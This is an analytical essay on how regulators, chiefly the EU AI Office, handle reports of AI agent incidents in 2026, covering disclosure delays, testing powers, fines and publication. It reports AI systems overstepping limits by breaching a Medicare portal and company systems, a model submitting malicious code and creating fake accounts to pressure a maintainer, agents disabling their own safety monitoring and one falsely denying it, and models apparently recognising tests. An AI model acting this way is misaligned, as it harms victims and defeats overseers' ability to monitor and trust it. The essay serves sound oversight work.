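In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026). The delay was therefore between 63 and 121 days, depending on the exact dates. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

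How serious this delay was depends on when OpenAI found out. If a company discovers a June breach in September and reports it that day, its monitoring is poor, but it is worse to discover the breach in June and wait until September to report it, because that keeps the victim from protecting itself. The total delay is the same in both cases, so an authority should always ask for the dates of both the event and its discovery.

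The Australian government was also the victim, which makes the argument for prompt notice much simpler. It had an interest in knowing that somebody had entered its portal, whether or not an AI law covered the event or the harm was serious.

### Claude's attacks on three organisations

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission already knew about these intrusions, as it had about the Hugging Face incident. Foo quotes officials who expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to send more information and said they would see whether they needed to follow up.

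This case shows one benefit of privately telling a regulator first. The Commission had reports of similar incidents from two competing developers within days of each other and could ask whether they shared a cause, a comparison neither company could easily have made alone. OpenAI's disclosure may also have prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour or to publish sooner, but the timing alone does not prove this.

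### The British institute's own test

The fifth case reverses the usual direction of reporting because a government body ran the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident" (October 2026). Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026).

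The institute published its investigation two to four months after the test. Reporting laws are designed for cases where a developer has information the state lacks, so they are of little use when the state's own testers cause the problem. The institute deserves credit for investigating and publishing, but it was examining its own work. After an accident like this, another government's institute could review the logs and check the conclusions.

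### Where the time went

The table puts the five cases side by side. Dashes mark steps with no confirmed date or name.

| Case | Noticed first by | Developer aware | Authority told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 10–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Commission, by 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | Weeks before 5 September | Commission, undisclosed date | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
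| Medicare portal, June | – | – | Australian government, September | – |
| Three organisations, Anthropic's tests | – | – | Commission, before 30 July | 30 July |
| British institute's test, July | – | – | The institute is a public body | Full investigation in October |

The total delay consists of detection delay, the time a developer takes to realise that its model was involved, and disclosure delay, the time it then takes to tell somebody. In the Hugging Face incident, detection took ten days and disclosure took one. A stricter reporting deadline would have saved at most a day, while better monitoring could have saved up to ten. In the wiki incident, OpenAI knew for weeks before it confirmed anything publicly, so a publication deadline would have shortened the delay substantially.

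Regulators can shorten disclosure delay more easily than detection delay, because they can set a deadline and fine a company that misses it. To shorten detection delay, they have to look at how a developer monitors its agents, including the ones it uses only for research. When outsiders notice first, as with Hugging Face and the wiki, it also helps if they know whom to tell.

### OpenAI's promise to disclose more

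When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said industry standards for reporting such events were overdue and promised a voluntary disclosure framework within weeks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". Johnston wants lawmakers to expand American transparency laws so that the public hears about the next incident whichever company causes it.

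OpenAI began to disclose more. Fortune reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026) that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", October 2026). OpenAI disclosed these cases voluntarily, and outsiders might otherwise never have heard of them.

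The Next Web asked whether the framework would set a threshold for misbehaviour that causes no damage. This is probably the most important question, because without a threshold a developer can decide case by case which embarrassing events to mention. A useful framework would also commit the company to a time limit that starts when its staff first suspect a problem, and to telling affected organisations before the public. Outsiders could then check each disclosure against those commitments. But a framework can only bind the company that adopts it, and the company can change it.

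### Sorting reports and asking questions

A report does not oblige the AI Office to take enforcement action. The Office's staff first have to decide how urgently each report needs attention. That would depend largely on whether the harm is continuing, whether other models probably have the same problem, and whether the developer's account is complete. The Hugging Face case needed attention on all three counts. The wiki case was less urgent because the agents had already stopped posting, but there was just as much reason to ask whether other models had the same problem.

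Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Act gives the office three powers meant to escalate in sequence. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it test a model, and Article 93 lets it require changes.

Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other compliance material. A developer that refuses, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined, so a formal request carries much more force than an informal one. The office can also use this power to ask about what an incident report leaves out. After the Hugging Face report, for example, it could ask who saw the warning signs in May, what they recommended and who decided to continue.

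### Testing a model without the developer watching

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if documents are not enough to establish whether its developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and published it a day later. It took effect on 10 August.

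Under the regulation, the Commission may request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. This is much more access than most outside testers have received. The access must be appropriate to what the Commission wants to find out, so an evaluation may not use all of it.

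The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Like the Code's limits on storing external testers' inputs, this keeps the developer from learning the test questions. But logs help people contain an agent and work out what went wrong. After the accidents of summer 2026, the Commission would be unwise to test an agent for hacking without keeping a record. It can keep its own logs and let the developer see only what is needed to respond to an emergency.

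The Hugging Face case shows why this access matters. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A regulator that tested only the public product might see almost no compromises and conclude that the incident was a fluke. It would need to test the model under the conditions that produced the incident.

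The regulator would also need the right model. An internal research model did most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, took part with reduced safeguards. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later moved the weights to restricted storage. These steps reduced the danger and preserved the evidence. An authority that learns of a similar incident should ask the developer at once to keep the weights and logs, or it may be impossible to reproduce the behaviour. If the model never goes on sale, the authority may have to rely on the developer's cooperation.

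Replaying an incident can also reveal facts missing from the original report. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, even though the model's answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often. An authority checking a fix would have to work out whether the model had improved or had only recognised the test.

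### Choosing independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout the appointment. The Commission normally finds them through an open call and can keep a standing list to avoid a new selection for every case. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

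Developers may object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto the choice. This seems right, because a developer might know about a conflict of interest that the Commission missed, but would also have a motive to reject the most capable tester.

The independence rules will be hard to apply because the field is so small. Many of the best evaluators have recently worked for developers under contract, including METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face review. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider these contracts, but they don't automatically disqualify an evaluator. Applying the rule strictly may leave the Commission with experts who have never tested a frontier model, but if it is too lenient, a former contractor may end up judging the developer that hired it.

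### What the draft's critics got

The Future of Life Institute commented on a draft of the regulation in April 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supported access to weights and infrastructure, the power to switch off logging, and the power to order interim measures. All three are in the final text. The institute also made seven recommendations, which had less influence on the final text.

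| Recommendation | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts' independence and skills | Partly met: experts must declare interests, and the Commission may dismiss them if serious doubts arise |
| Interim measures during proceedings, and explicitly for models already on sale | Not met: the power applies before proceedings open |
| Confidentiality for the identity of businesses that complain | Not met explicitly |
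| Rules for periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies | Not met: the text mentions them but sets no grounds or amounts |
| Publication of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Not met |
| Evaluations long enough for the model's complexity and risk | Not met: the Commission decides case by case |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not explicit, but employee-level access could cover both |

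The institute had complained that the draft did not require experts to declare their interests. The final version requires this but has no provision on publishing the declarations. It also omits the institute's proposed 12-month ban on experts joining a developer after an evaluation, which would have reduced the temptation to be lenient. For comparison, the European Medicines Agency considers experts' employment in the drug industry over the previous three years.

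Because there are so few qualified candidates, the institute proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, and tightening the limits on past relationships after that. The final text does not include this transition period.

The lack of protection for complainants could matter most in practice. A business that builds on a developer's model may be the first to see a serious problem, but if it complains, the developer could retaliate with worse access or higher prices. The regulation protects business secrets and other confidential information, and the Commission might decide that this covers a complainant's identity, but a business that fears retaliation would have to rely on the Commission doing so.

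### Orders, emergency measures and fines

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), when the Commission is dissatisfied it can require corrective or risk-reducing measures and, in serious cases, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act also provides for a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a binding commitment to isolate test environments would be more useful than a recall, because the main model was never on sale.

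The Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a first look suggests that the developer broke the law. These measures can include stopping a model from going on the market. The requirement for an apparent breach could cause difficulty, because a model might become dangerous even if its developer has done nothing clearly unlawful.

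Even an emergency order would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack, because the agents went from running code in one part of the system to broad administrative access in under 13 hours. Only the two companies' security teams could have reacted that fast. A regulator has more influence over whether the developer can run the same kind of test again, and with what precautions.

Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Companies can be fined for breaching their main duties or for refusing access or corrective measures.

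Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The period starts on the next working day, so if the Commission sent its findings on Monday 1 February 2027, the earliest deadline would be 22 February. The reply may be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The developer can see the evidence against it, but only its outside lawyers and experts can see some of the confidential documents. These safeguards slow the process but make a court less likely to overturn the result.

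The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. This gives the Commission time to investigate the incidents of 2026 properly. But the breach of Hugging Face came three weeks before the Commission's power to fine began, so a developer could argue that the Commission cannot fine conduct from before that date, even though the duties already applied.

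### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026, but it was preparing to. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

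The inquiry has followed the Act's sequence of powers. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the office's first requests more generally. According to Constantin, they went to the world's most advanced developers and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

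The Commission can open proceedings without having found a breach, and can close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can already ask questions and test models without opening a case. But a formal case would force it to take a position on the disputed question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission might get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly, though legal experts doubt that this would work.

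A cautious regulator might prefer to negotiate commitments rather than risk a court ruling that narrows its powers. Negotiation could improve containment sooner, but other developers would still not know what the law requires of them. Herbosch and Bastians raised doubts about which future incidents are reportable, so a clear decision would be useful even if the Commission lost part of the case.

### Do regulators have enough people?

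The AI Office had about 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Next Web put the unit responsible for the new enforcement powers at 36 people. They have to read Model Reports, answer developers' questions and prepare legal decisions as well as investigate incidents.

Suppose a serious case occupies four people for three months, an invented but modest figure. If all 36 staff did nothing else, they could handle nine cases at a time, or 36 a year. OpenAI alone had published 19 cases by mid-October. Most of them probably needed far less work than the Hugging Face case, but staff would have to look at each one to know that. One incident produced a 37-page report from OpenAI and 91 pages from the outside reviewers, much of it highly technical.

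The Commission can call on a scientific panel and ENISA for help. In June 2026 it appointed the panel's 60 members (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They have experience in fields including frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

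These arrangements provide expertise more easily than staff time. Most panel members are academics, and their two-year appointments to advise the Commission do not make them full-time incident investigators. AI Office staff still have to frame the questions, check the answers and write a decision that will withstand a court challenge. The office therefore benefits from short, precise reports that follow a common template, and it has reason to request raw logs only where they could change its decision.

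A regulator with few investigators will also tend to pursue incidents that are already in the news, because ignoring them would look negligent. But the wiki and Hugging Face cases became public partly through outsiders, and an unpublicized report about a more dangerous failure might deserve the time more. The three sorting questions would help the office resist this pressure, especially if it recorded why it left a case alone.

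### Telling other regulators and developers

No treaty or common system sends an AI incident report to every affected government, so a report to the European Commission doesn't automatically reach anybody else. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The Australian government therefore depended on somebody deciding to tell it.

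Other developers can have as much reason to know about an incident. Two companies' models escaped from hacking tests in the same summer, so a third company running similar tests would have benefited from an early warning. Developers also need such warnings to meet the Code's duty to reassess a model after an incident with a similar one, but the implementing regulation has no special procedure for sending them.

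The Commission's secrecy rules could also slow its warnings. If a company claims that information obtained for proceedings is confidential and the Commission wants to disclose it anyway, the company gets a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The Commission can often avoid this delay by leaving the disputed details out of a warning. For example, it would not need to reveal OpenAI's network design to tell developers to check whether agents in separate tests can communicate.

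Sharing reports carries the same risks of leaks and espionage as sharing software vulnerabilities. An office could reduce them by telling most recipients only the type of failure and the recommended precautions, and giving the technical details to those who need them to fix the problem. It should tell affected organisations first. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials when OpenAI called, but another victim might not have noticed the theft.

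### Should the public see incident reports?

Uuk argues that the public needs to know how well the Commission does its job. Parliament and the press cannot judge whether an authority is strict, lenient or overwhelmed if its evaluations and decisions stay secret. The Future of Life Institute therefore wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each completed evaluation, without trade secrets. Publication also helps customers choose between products and lets researchers look for patterns across companies.

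The Hugging Face case is some evidence for openness. Hugging Face published its account while it was still investigating, which gave OpenAI and everyone else a chance to recognise the attack. Matching credentials provided the final link, so OpenAI might have found it without the publication. But if both companies had stayed silent, other developers would have learned nothing about a new kind of attack.

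The arguments against publication are strongest in the first days. Early accounts may be wrong or incomplete, as OpenAI's later additions show. A detailed report can help attackers before companies have fixed the flaws. It can also embarrass a victim who did nothing wrong, which may be why OpenAI refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1" in its technical report. During formal proceedings, the accused company has a right to answer before the Commission presents its findings as established.

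Some people also fear that publication would make developers report less. This is a serious concern where reporting is voluntary or the legal threshold is vague, because a company can decide that an event doesn't qualify. It is less serious where the duty to report is clear and a regulator can fine companies for not reporting. The concern also applies mainly to publishing the full report. A company that must tell victims about a breach anyway loses little if the regulator confirms the basic facts.

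A reasonable compromise would be for the authority to publish the most urgent facts within about a week: the developer's name, the type of incident, whether it is over and what users should do. It could withhold the methods until the flaws are fixed, and the victim's name unless the victim agrees to its release. When it closes the case, it could publish a summary of the cause and the corrective measures.

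The authority should also publish three dates for each case: when the incident began, when the developer learned of it, and when the report arrived. These dates would reveal almost nothing to an attacker or a competitor, but anyone could use them to see whether the delay came from poor monitoring or from reluctance to report. In the wiki case, the Commission has so far withheld the date the report arrived.
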